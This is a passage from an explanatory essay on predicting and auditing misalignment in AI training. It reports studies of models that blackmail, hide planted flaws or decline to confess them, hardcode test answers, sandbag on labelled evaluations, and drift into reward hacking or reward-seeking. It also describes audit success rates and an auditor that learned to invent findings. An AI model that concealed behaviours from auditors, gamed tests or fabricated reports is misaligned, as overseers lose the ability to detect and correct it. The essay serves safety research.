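About 3 million tokens (word fragments) of a different kind of data matched the result from 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios. In this data, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, so the AI never has to resist temptation itself. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's published principles, the rate was 19%.

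In a separate experiment, training on documents about those principles and on stories of well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Such gains persisted when the researchers then put Haiku-class models through further reinforcement learning.

Anthropic later applied these methods to its production models, starting with Claude Opus 4.5, which tested whether findings from older models carry over to newer ones. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the original scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the test, also got close to zero on blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. One would have expected this from the experiments on Sonnet 4, but it isn't a clean confirmation because Anthropic improved other parts of its training at the same time. Kutasov and colleagues also have no systematic evidence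 on how the methods scale, and they don't expect the methods to prevent reward hacking in environments that encourage it.

### What ten clean runs exclude

Suppose the company wants to estimate its recipe's failure rate. It trains ten agents with different random seeds, and none misbehaves. The rule for testing a frozen agent applies again, with each training run as one trial. A recipe that produces a bad agent 26% of the time has about a 5% chance of producing none in ten runs, so the company can rule out only failure rates above about 26% at 95% confidence.

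Lowering the limit to 1% would take 299 clean training runs. Three clean runs, the number of seeds that Wang and colleagues used for each dataset, exclude only rates above 63%. Asking each agent 10,000 questions instead of 100 measures those ten agents more precisely, but the sample is still ten training runs.

The 26% is an upper bound, and the real rate may be much lower. If an overseer starts by considering every failure rate equally likely, then after ten clean runs they would put the chance of a failure in the next run at 1 in 12, which is still far too high for most purposes.

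The result also covers only the recipe that the company ran. If the ten agents were smaller than the real one, or if their data contained more ordinary chat, the calculation applies to the real recipe only if someone can argue that the difference doesn't matter. More runs can't settle that argument. If there is a 10% chance that small models are too weak to develop the failure, a thousand runs of small models without a failure would not lower that chance. A failure in a stand-in is more informative, because it at least gives the company something specific to look for in the real agent.

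The calculation also takes for granted that the company can recognise a bad agent when it has trained one.

### AuditBench and the chance of catching a hidden flaw

Researchers can measure how often an audit finds a hidden flaw only if they know the flaw is there. With natural misbehaviour they usually don't, and *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives this as the reason for planting flaws instead. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 flaws in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. One version flatters every user, another secretly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third hardcodes the answers to test cases that it can't solve.

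The researchers planted each behaviour in one of two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. Many of the models then confessed when asked directly, so the researchers trained them not to, again in one of two ways. The milder method used only good examples of not confessing, while the harsher one also penalised confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of planting and two ways of hiding them gave 56 models.

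The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, ending each investigation with ten guesses, and succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which raised this to 58.0%, used a helper model to write the openings of many different texts, which the target then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools for inspecting the model's internals did worse than this, and one meant to make the target more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%, because the target began reporting faults it didn't have.

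Good evidence didn't always lead to a correct guess. For the model that hardcodes test answers, one internal tool pointed to features about competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

The way the researchers had planted and hidden the behaviour made a very large difference:

| Target models | Success rate |
|---|---|
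| Trained on documents, milder hiding: best tool | 86.6% |
| Trained on documents, milder hiding: average of all tools | 51.3% |
| Trained on conversations, harsher hiding: average of all tools | 22.2% |

On the hardest models, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

These figures determine how much a clean audit should reassure the overseer. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that the coding agent has a hidden flaw, and suppose the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit catches 87% of flaws, a clean result lowers the chance to about 3%. If it catches 22%, the chance falls only to about 16%. The overseer cannot know which of AuditBench's models the coding agent would resemble.

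A low detection rate also undermines the ten clean runs. If each audit independently has a 22% chance of catching a flawed agent, a recipe that produces a flawed agent every time would still pass all ten audits about 8% of the time. The ten clean results therefore can't rule out any rate of flawed agents at 95% confidence.

Even the 22% may overstate the auditor's success, since a judge who knew the planted behaviour picked out the correct guess. A real overseer would receive ten guesses and have to work out which, if any, was right. Training auditors to find planted behaviours can make this worse. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026), an auditor rewarded for alarming findings learned to make them up, and one rewarded for naming the planted behaviour learned to state conclusions it hadn't established.

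They got better results by having a judge compare pairs of investigations and by including harmless targets among the flawed ones, which kept false alarms below 1%. The final auditor, based on Haiku 4.5, matched the larger Claude Opus 4.6 on their tests. They planted the practice behaviours through written instructions, but the auditor's skill carried over to AuditBench's models, whose behaviours came from training. This transfer is encouraging, although the flaws were planted deliberately in both cases.

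### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

The main objection to this line of work is that a flaw researchers plant in a model may differ from one that arises unprompted. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, show that the difference could be large. They compared the internal activity of 33 model organisms with that of the original models on the first few words of random web pages. The comparison revealed the planted behaviour even though the pages were unrelated to it. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the comparison produced words such as "stocks" and "investments". An AI investigator given this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

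They attribute this to the training examples all sharing one theme, which the model then carries everywhere. A real training run covers thousands of subjects and might leave no such trace. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their own models may be unrealistically easy to audit for this reason.

Minder and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated text mostly removed the trace, but this fix did not work reliably in a later study. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to build 61 small organisms with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They matched the strength of each quirk across methods, so that no version was easier to detect merely because its quirk was stronger. In eight comparisons using one detection tool, adding unrelated data made the quirk harder to find in two, easier to find in two,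 and made little difference in four.

The most realistic method was to work the quirk into the data of the model's original training, not add it afterwards. Quirks trained this way were usually among the hardest to detect. Training a fresh model on an organism's outputs takes less compute and also made quirks harder to detect. The same detection tool succeeded only 16.3% of the time on these copies, compared with 41.1% for the organisms trained directly. For copies of organisms that had learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the figure was about 6%, lower than the 10.8% for the realistic method. Shuffling the order of the training data changed the results little, so the differences come mostly from the method rather than chance.

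So planted flaws look too easy to find, but crude training can also cause the opposite error by damaging the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined organisms that followed a hidden rule when answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car. One could no longer give any explanation for its answers, which made it harder to audit. In a set of 19 other organisms, a tool that reads likely words from a model's inner layers worked better on those that had kept more of the original model's general knowledge. Wang, Bau and Wallace propose checking that an organism shows the planted behaviour, keeps its general abilities, and has natural-looking outputs and internal activity. All 11 earlier projects they list had measured the planted behaviour, but none had fully measured general chat ability.

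Defenders of model organisms can reply that some of them now arise from fairly ordinary training. Anthropic didn't teach its cheating model to sabotage safety research, and the people who wrote the upvoted chemistry answers weren't trying to corrupt a language model. This is a good reply to the claim that such failures are artificial, but it helps less with the other two uses. The researchers still chose the conditions, including the hints about cheating, so we can't tell from the experiments how often the failure would arise without those conditions. And if a flaw arises by itself, no one has a complete list of what the auditor should have found, so a detection rate is hard to calculate.

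Researchers therefore have to choose between flaws they fully know and flaws that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of organism, since nobody knows which kind best resembles a future model. An overseer could take a tool's lowest success rate across these organisms as a cautious estimate, but that rate wouldn't be a bound, because a natural flaw could be harder to find than any researchers have planted. Szablewski and colleagues expect flaws from earlier stages of training to be harder to detect than the ones they built.

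An audit has already missed a serious natural flaw in one case. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic reports that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviours, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the rules.

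## Forecasting a training run from its data and early steps

The company can learn from a stand-in only after training it, and a closer stand-in costs more to train. A forecast replaces the training run with something cheaper, such as a formula fitted to earlier runs, an AI system that reads the dataset, or a measurement taken at the first training step. Developers have forecast average performance this way for years. Forecasts of misbehaviour are newer and much less accurate.

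### Loss

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and developers average this over a large body of text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to their losses:

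L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite data. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

The largest of these models had about 16 billion weights. DeepMind then trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. At that loss, a model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%. DeepMind's older model Gopher had four times as many weights but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, which took a similar amount of computation. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99. Chinchilla should therefore outperform Gopher,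 and it did.

The constants are uncertain. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024 and got 1.82 for E. The two versions predict losses that differ by only about 0.04 for Chinchilla, but by 0.13 with unlimited weights and data. A trend can also break, as OpenAI's did in 2026, when its losses began falling much faster.

Even a perfect forecast of the loss would barely help predict rare harm. Suppose that on one token in 10,000, the coding agent gave the right token only 1/150 of the probability it should have. Its average loss would rise by (ln 150)/10,000, or 0.0005, which is less than a hundredth of the difference in loss between Chinchilla and Gopher.

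### Scores under reinforcement learning

A score on a set of tasks can't exceed 100%, so forecasts of reinforcement learning use a curve that levels off. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues did this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a study that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Their curve can be written as

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

R₀ is the score at the start, R_max is the ceiling, C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. The researchers fitted the curve to smaller runs and to the early part of longer ones, then used it to predict the rest, including a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours. Some changes to the recipe raised the ceiling, while others only helped the model reach it faster. A company that picks the recipe with the best early score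 can therefore end up with one that has a lower ceiling.

The forecast depends on how much of the run the company has already seen. For example, two recipes with s = 1 might both start at 20%. The first has a ceiling of 60% and reaches its halfway point at 10,000 GPU-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 100% and reaches its halfway point at 20,000. After 1,000 GPU-hours they score 23.6% and 23.8%, too close to tell apart in practice. After 10,000 they score 40% and 47%, and after 100,000 they score 56% and 87%.

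Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run on about 10,500 GPUs that produced over 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks. Performance kept improving as compute increased and showed no sign of leveling off, so the data contain little information about where it would.

A coding agent can get a high score by solving the tasks or by cheating on its tests, so the overseer could accurately forecast the score and still not know how the agent would get it.

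### A benchmark for forecasting misalignment

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen and colleagues try to predict misbehaviour directly. Their benchmark has over 5,000 questions, each about one model, one fine-tuning dataset and one failure mode, such as sycophancy (when a model flatters users or agrees with them when it shouldn't).

They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 failure modes. Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 answers that show one kind of failure in one subject and that all got past an automated safety monitor. Six contain ordinary questions and answers on subjects such as astronomy and music theory. The other 16 come from two real collections of training conversations. Some of these were left clean, and in the rest, examples of a failure make up 10%, 25% or 50% of the data.

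Each failure mode has 200 multiple-choice questions, each with exactly one misaligned answer. In one question, a user asks whether putting all their savings into high-risk investments is "a bold and smart move", and one of the four replies agrees enthusiastically. Each model answers every question 20 times, and its score is the share of misaligned choices.

A failure counts as having emerged if it meets two conditions. It must increase significantly (p < 0.05) in a statistical test that compares the model with an earlier version of itself, question by question. The increase must also exceed a minimum for that model, based on how far its scores drift after harmless fine-tuning, because with 200 questions an increase of only about half a percentage point can be significant. In the cases used for the final test, about 22% of the failures emerged.

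This definition is sensible for studying emergent misalignment, but half a percentage point is 50 times the coding agent's entire permitted rate of harm. An increase too small to count in the benchmark could therefore still be far too large for the company.

The final test reproduces the situation of a developer with a new model. Chen and colleagues trained their forecaster on results from the 12 weaker models and tested it on the five strongest, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. They also held back some datasets, so each of the 426 test cases pairs a model and a dataset that were both absent from the forecaster's training data.

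### Four signals

The forecaster combines four numbers, all of which are available before the target model is fine-tuned:

- The base rate is how often this failure mode emerged in the training cases. Some failures are much more common than others.
- The data-corruption score comes from an AI auditor, GPT-5, which searches the dataset and writes a short report on any corrupting patterns. Another AI reader then scores how coherently those patterns push a model towards the failure in question. The score is an average of five readings.
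- The broad-spillover score is the highest data-corruption score that the dataset gets for any of the failure modes. Data that strongly teach one kind of misbehaviour often cause others, as in emergent misalignment.
- The model's susceptibility is how often it already chooses the misaligned answers before fine-tuning.

A logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum to a probability, combines them. Its assessment of the data depends almost entirely on the spillover score, which had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failure modes that emerged. Susceptibility was only a weak signal.

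Chen and colleagues compare forecasters mainly by AUROC, the probability that a forecaster gives a randomly chosen failure that emerged a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure that did not emerge. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The target model, predicting its own behaviour | 0.448 |
| Frontier models, asked directly | 0.48–0.65 |
| Open model trained on the benchmark's answers | 0.682 |
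| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four signals | 0.785 |
| Logistic regression on the four signals | 0.801 |

Most of the improvement comes from the signals, since GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases nearly as well as the regression once it had all four. But its probabilities were much less accurate. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, was 0.206, compared with 0.134 for the regression. Always forecasting 22% would have done better than GPT-5.6 Sol, scoring about 0.172.

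The regression also beat a majority vote among the 12 weaker models after each was fine-tuned on the same dataset. A cautious company might train models like these as stand-ins, and on this benchmark an AI system that read the data did better than a count of their results. But a majority vote is a crude way to use stand-ins because it ignores how strongly each one changed.

### What 69.7% accuracy buys

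Chen and colleagues converted the forecaster's probabilities into yes-or-no predictions using a cut-off chosen on separate data. They then resampled the test cases so that the failure had emerged in half of them. The forecaster was right in 69.7% of these cases, where guessing would give 50%. When asked directly, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 scored 48.8% and 51.0%.

In practice only 22% of the failures emerge. Suppose the forecaster makes both kinds of error equally often, so it misses 30.3% of real failures and raises a false alarm on 30.3% of harmless cases. Out of 1,000 cases:

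| | Failure emerges | No failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster flags it | 153 | 236 | 390 |
| Forecaster clears it | 67 | 544 | 610 |

(Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.) The forecast halves the risk from 22% to about 11%, since 67 of the 610 cases it clears still go wrong. But the company has to investigate or rewrite 39% of its cases, and about three in five of those would have been fine.

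A more cautious cut-off would clear fewer cases. If the forecaster caught 90% of real failures at the same balanced accuracy, it would raise a false alarm on about half of the harmless cases. It would then flag nearly 60% of all cases, and about 5% of the cases it cleared would go wrong.

Each of these figures covers one failure mode, and the company cares about all 16. If the coding agent's dataset were cleared on every one, and each failure had an independent 11% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one would be about 84%. The failures probably overlap heavily, since one broad push can cause many of them. But even if they overlapped completely, the chance would be 11%.

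So the forecast is useful for choosing which dataset to look at first, or which of five candidate datasets to try, but the finished model still needs testing.

### From multiple choice to conversation

A model that picks the wrong option in a quiz may behave differently in a long conversation. Chen and colleagues examined this by using their forecaster to clean data. In each round, the forecaster predicts which failures a dataset will cause. An AI classifier, given this prediction, checks every example and deletes those that show the predicted behaviour.

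They first applied this to 1,000 conversations from the public collection UltraChat, all of which had already passed content moderation. On the multiple-choice questions, the cleaned data added the least misalignment for all four models tested, with one tie. However, results were mixed when they compared cleaning with deleting the same number of examples at random.

They then examined versions of GPT-4.1 with Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models through simulated conversations. The concerning-behaviour score rose by 0.09 after training on the cleaned data, by 0.13 after training on the original data, and by 0.12 after training on data filtered the ordinary way, without forecasts. The error bars for the cleaned and original data overlapped, so the benefit of cleaning might be due to chance. Any reduction in concerning behaviour appeared only in the longest audits, of 30 turns.

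One possible reason is that deleting bad-looking examples removes less of the cause than expected. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied three unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail in a contrived scenario. Another AI model, the teacher, had written the answers used for fine-tuning. Replacing the teacher's answers to some small sets of prompts with a different teacher's answers removed the date confusion and the blackmail, but deleting the same prompts didn't. The traits seem to come from something spread throughout the teacher's answers. Engels and Nanda don't know which examples, or which features of them, are responsible, and an auditor looking for bad content would have trouble identifying them.

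Forecasting how one trait spreads to another is hard even when researchers choose which trait to train. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)* (megasilverfist, 2026) reports on a contest to forecast this spread among 24 behavioural tendencies. The organisers had trained models to have more or less of each tendency and measured the effect on all the others. Entrants had to predict those effects before seeing the data. The organisers scored predictions by rank correlation, with a highest possible score of 0.85. The best outside entry scored 0.36 or 0.28, depending on how the organisers counted its blank predictions. The best of the organisers' own theories, based on human psychology, scored 0.30.

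The benchmark leaves the coding agent's case largely untested. Its datasets have 1,000 examples, compared with the company's 100,000. They cover only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model copies example answers, and not reinforcement learning, where models usually learn to cheat. The forecaster also needs someone to name the failure, although Chen and colleagues suggest the spillover score could warn of failures nobody has named.

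### Simulating the effect of data inside the untrained model

Some harmful datasets contain nothing a reader could object to. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a preference from data that never mention it, such as sequences of numbers written by another model that has the preference. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to detect such effects from how the model represents the data before training on them.

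A language model processes text in layers, and each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Wang and colleagues run each training example through the model and record the hidden state of its last token at every layer. They average these over the dataset. Then they ask the untrained model some test questions, and while it is answering they add the average, multiplied by a strength α, to its hidden states:

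new state = original state + α × (average state of the training data)

The model's answers are the forecast. No weights change, so the method needs no training at all.

The model organisms from the previous section give some reason to think this might work. Narrow fine-tuning left a trace of its subject in their internal activity, even on unrelated text. If fine-tuning mainly adds a roughly constant vector to the hidden states, adding a constant vector by hand should imitate it.

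Wang and colleagues tested the method on four datasets that give a model a hidden preference. People and AI systems had screened out every example with a visible link to that preference. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each item as its favourite animal, leader or place.

| Item | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
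| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

Neither a keyword search nor asking GPT-4o to read the data found any of the preferences. The new method got the first two about right. It predicted a small rise for Reagan, but the trained model named him almost every time. It also predicted a rise for New York, but the trained model stopped naming it. Training on ordinary data had the same effect, so the fall came from something about training in general, which the average of the data doesn't capture.

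Before fine-tuning, the model gave unsafe answers to 40.8% of hostile prompts. Fine-tuning on insecure code raised the rate to 45.4%, compared with a forecast of 44.9%. Fine-tuning on secure code raised it more, to 47.9%, compared with a forecast of 45.1%. The secure-code result matters for the coding agent because a company might assume that code without security holes can't make a model less safe.

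The forecasts took between a tenth and just over a quarter as long as fine-tuning. An average over four of the Reagan dataset's 8,747 examples was enough to predict a rise.

The weakness is the choice of α. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and used the best result as the forecast, but an overseer who hasn't trained the model can't know which result is best. The choice also affects the forecast a lot. For Reagan, moderate values gave forecasts of around 15% to 21%, but at α = 3 the model began to produce gibberish and the rate dropped, in one case to zero. A fair test would fix α using some datasets and then forecast the results for others.

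Every example in these datasets also carried the same hidden preference. In a real dataset, a few hundred harmful examples among 100,000 would barely change the average. Wang and colleagues leave such mixtures for later work.

### The first training step

Another way to forecast a training run is to start it and examine the first steps. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) measures the first update of fine-tuning to check whether it already points towards broad misalignment.

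The measurement needs a quantity that changes smoothly. For each test question, Nadaf takes a misaligned answer and an aligned answer of similar length and computes the margin, which is the log-probability of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one. A higher margin means that the misaligned answer is more probable relative to the aligned one. The derivative of the margin with respect to the weights, combined with the direction of the first update, gives the rate at which that update raises the margin. Calculating this rate takes much less compute than calculating MAGIC's metagradients, because it ignores all training after the first step.

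Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on insecure code and compared the forecast with the change in margins at six later points, up to step 375. Across 75 groups of questions, the correlation was between 0.77 and 0.80, so the first step accounts for about 60% of the variation. The relationship was nearly the same at step 20 as at step 375, so for this model, at least, a company could have learned most of the pattern by stopping after 20 steps.

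However, the first step mostly predicts which questions are easy to move. Nadaf also fine-tuned the model on the same insecure code presented as material for a security course, a framing that had largely prevented broad misalignment in earlier experiments. The readings for the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99. The version without the educational framing pushed the margins up more in 69% of the groups, but the difference was only about 7% of the push common to both. Ordinary, harmless chat data pushed the margins up more than the insecure code did.

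An overseer trying to tell whether the dataset was dangerous would therefore learn little from this reading. The models' answers didn't separate the datasets in the expected way either. A judge rated 1.8% to 5.2% of answers as misaligned after training on the insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. These results come from one model, in which misalignment was fairly weak, and larger models might show a clearer difference.

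### How traits spread under reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model answers to copy, while reinforcement learning works on what the model already does. The model tries a task many times, and training makes the attempts that score well more likely. This makes it possible to forecast how common a behaviour will become from how common it is now and how much it raises the score.

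The replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, gives a simple forecast of this kind. If a share p of attempts show a behaviour, and a is the behaviour's advantage multiplied by the speed of learning, then

dp/dt = a × p × (1 − p)

A behaviour spreads slowly when it is rare, because few attempts show it and can be rewarded. It spreads fastest when about half of attempts show it, and slowly again when nearly all do. If p is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, the odds, p/(1 − p), grow exponentially, by a factor of e^a per step. The Hedge algorithm's weights change in the same way, except that Hedge uses losses where training uses rewards.

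Suppose cheating on tests has an advantage of a = 0.01. If 1% of the coding agent's attempts cheat at the start, half of its attempts will cheat after about 460 steps. If only 1 in 10,000 cheat at the start, reaching half takes about 920 steps. Making cheating 100 times rarer at the start therefore only doubles the time, but it takes about 100 times as many samples to find the cheating before training. An overseer who samples 1,000 attempts before training and sees no cheating has very little reason to forecast none afterwards.

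The equation also keeps any behaviour with a starting share of zero at zero, so the forecast leaves out any behaviour that first appears during training. The advantage won't stay constant in a real run. Cheating has a large advantage on a task the agent can't solve, and a much smaller one once the agent has learned to solve it honestly.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework called trait selection decomposition. It aims to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning by measuring the separate training pressures that raise or lower their rates. Earlier discussions of whether training would favour, for example, a model that cares only about its score relied mostly on qualitative arguments. By measuring these pressures, a company could identify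 which part of its training changed a trait's rate and adjust that part.

The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in every kind of task. One such strategy is reward-seeking, where the model works out what the grader will reward and produces it. A calculation based on the replicator equation shows why. Suppose training runs for 1,000 steps, and each step in which a strategy succeeds multiplies its weight by e^0.01, or about 1.01. At the start, 10% of attempts use a trick that works in only one kind of task, and 1 in 10,000 use reward-seeking, which works in all of them.

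If all 1,000 steps use one kind of task, both strategies grow by the same factor, so the trick keeps its initial lead. By the end of training, the model uses the trick in 99.9% of attempts and reward-seeking in 0.1%. If the steps are instead divided equally among 20 kinds of task, each with its own trick, each trick gets only 50 steps of reinforcement, while reward-seeking gets all 1,000. On any kind of task, the model then ends up using reward-seeking in about 67% of attempts and the trick in about 5%.

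*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a different toy model. Even if reward-seeking is less likely at the start, enough extra variety in training can make it dominate by the end. On a log-log plot of starting probability against variety, the boundary between runs where it dominates and runs where it doesn't is roughly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires multiplying the variety by about the same factor.

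Developers usually vary training tasks on purpose, because a model that has learned 20 separate tricks generalises badly. If the prediction is right, this standard remedy could also encourage reward-seeking. A company that relies on small stand-in runs could miss the change, because a test run with two or three kinds of task might show only harmless tricks while the full run, with hundreds, produces reward-seeking. However, the calculation assumes that reward-seeking earns as much reward as each trick does. If working out what the grader rewards takes effort and often fails, reward-seeking has a smaller advantage, and the model could learn the tricks or honest work instead.

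### A model trained to predict experiments

Chen and colleagues' forecaster stopped improving after about 1,000 training cases. The research organisation Transluce wants to train a forecaster on far more data, covering many kinds of experiment. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes the plan to train one AI model to predict the results of experiments on another, called the subject model.

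Each experiment is a short Python program. It can give the subject model a prompt, alter its internal activity or fine-tune it on new data, and record what happens. One example tests for sandbagging, which is deliberately doing badly on a test. The program has an AI system write 20 coding tasks of a certain kind and gives each to the subject model twice, once labelled as a safety evaluation and once without the label. A judge model rates the replies from 0 to 10, and the program reports whether replies to the labelled tasks scored more than 1.5 points lower on average.

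The oversight model learns to predict any of a program's outputs from the others. Given a description of the tasks, it can predict whether there will be a gap. Given a gap, it can propose the kind of task that would produce one. The overseer would only have to write a check that detects the failure, whereas most of the other forecasts need someone to name both the failure and the conditions. Steinhardt hypothesises that any well-defined question about a model can take this form.

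Steinhardt argues that the training data can never be wrong, because running the program gives the right answer. This is true of the program's output, but the program may not measure what the overseer cares about. For example, if the subject model writes shorter replies to labelled tasks and the judge rates longer replies higher, the program will report sandbagging where there is none, and a well-trained oversight model will predict that false report. The plan partly addresses this by letting a person run the code and read the replies.

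Forecasts are quick to check when an experiment only involves prompts. Transluce could run huge numbers of these experiments, and an overseer could confirm a worrying forecast about the finished coding agent within minutes. When the experiment involves fine-tuning, each case used to train the oversight model needs its own fine-tuning run, so the model would probably have to learn from small runs. Its forecast for 100,000 examples would be an extrapolation that the company could confirm only by training the agent.

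## Whether a bound that ignores the learner can say enough

A learner-agnostic bound holds whenever its premises do, while a forecast about the coding agent can be wrong even when the company has done everything properly. Critics of such bounds mostly accept the proofs, but they doubt that a limit proved for every learner can be tight enough, or cover the right failures, to justify using a powerful model.

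### Capacity bounds and large networks

A capacity bound is meant to remove the need for fresh test tasks by using the training examples both to train the agent and to judge it. The calculation is the same as for choosing among checkpoints, except that the candidates are all the models that training could have produced. With N candidates, the chance that at least one model with a failure rate above p gets through n random examples without causing harm is at most N × e^(−np).

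The coding agent has 100,000 examples and a limit of 1 in 10,000, so e^(−np) is about 1 in 22,000. To keep the chance below 5%, N can be at most about 1,100. But a network with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each has 2^112,000,000,000 possible settings. With that N, the formula gives a bound of about 776,000 harmful actions per task, which rules nothing out because the overseer counts at most one per task.

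Classical theory has subtler measures of capacity than this, but they also fail to give useful bounds for large networks. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the largest number of inputs that a class of models can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can fit labels chosen by coin flips. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that ordinary image networks can fit random labels perfectly, so neither measure gives a useful limit on that data. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes the vacuous bounds mainly to the immense number of parameters in modern networks.

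Compression can tighten the bound, because the candidates don't all need an equal share of the 5% chance of error. If a model has a description b bits long, in a code fixed before anyone sees the data, the overseer can give it a fraction 2^(−b) of that 5%. If the model did no harm on the n examples, its failure rate is then at most (b ln 2 + ln 20)/n. The base model existed before the fine-tuning examples were drawn, so the company only has to describe the change that fine-tuning made. A change that can be described in 1,000 bits gives a limit of 0.7%. To reach a limit of 1 in 10,000, the description would have to be about 10 bits long.

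If the company searches for a good prompt instead of changing the weights, the list is much shorter. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 prompts of 20 tokens, and even equal shares give a limit of 0.22%. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* improves on equal shares by giving larger shares to prompts that are likely to suit the data.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) recounts how researchers got such bounds for real networks. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained one for a small network that reads handwritten digits, with random noise in its weights. Wenda Zhou and colleagues then used standard compression tools to get one for an image classifier trained on more than 1.2 million photographs. According to *Bound to Disagree* (2026), Sanae Lotfi and colleagues got tighter bounds from this approach in 2022 by using a code that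 favours models a short program can generate.

Lotfi and colleagues produced the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models in 2024. They compressed the models heavily and smoothed their predictions by mixing in a small, equal probability for every token. The proof requires a maximum loss, which smoothing provides. If a tenth of the probability is spread evenly over 50,000 tokens, every token has a probability of at least 1 in 500,000, so the loss can't exceed about 13.1.

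These first bounds counted each document as one sample. A second paper from 2024 counted tokens, which are far more numerous, but each depends on the tokens before it. Its proof uses Azuma's inequality, which limits how far a running total can drift when the direction of each step is unpredictable.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) gives a reason why larger models needn't have worse bounds. Chinchilla's recipe uses about 20 training tokens per weight. At 4 bits per weight, describing such a model takes 0.2 bits per training token, whatever its size. The losses of larger models also vary less, and compression reduces their accuracy less, so the bound improves with size.

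*Requential Coding* (2026) finds much shorter descriptions. For models of various sizes trained on 2 billion tokens, its bounds and the real test loss fall together as the models grow. The older method of rounding the weights was competitive only for small models trained for unusually long.

So capacity bounds for large language models no longer have to be vacuous. But they limit only average loss on text like the training text, and rare harm barely changes that average. They also apply to the compressed model, as *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* points out, and may not hold for the original model that the company deploys.

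An overseer who can draw fresh tasks avoids the problem with capacity, because the rule for testing a frozen agent works for a network of any size. The problem remains for an overseer who has only the training data, or who wants to know why training works.

### "Safe" and "safe until something changes"

Capacity bounds depend on how many rules the learner could have chosen, whatever those rules are. In the counting exercise with the numbers from 0 to 18, the rule that returns its input belongs to the class of functions ax + b, which has 361 members. The strange rule that sends 0 to 9 belongs to the class x³ − 4x² + ax + b, which also has 361. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the standard measures of capacity are the same for two such classes, so they give no reason to prefer the natural one.

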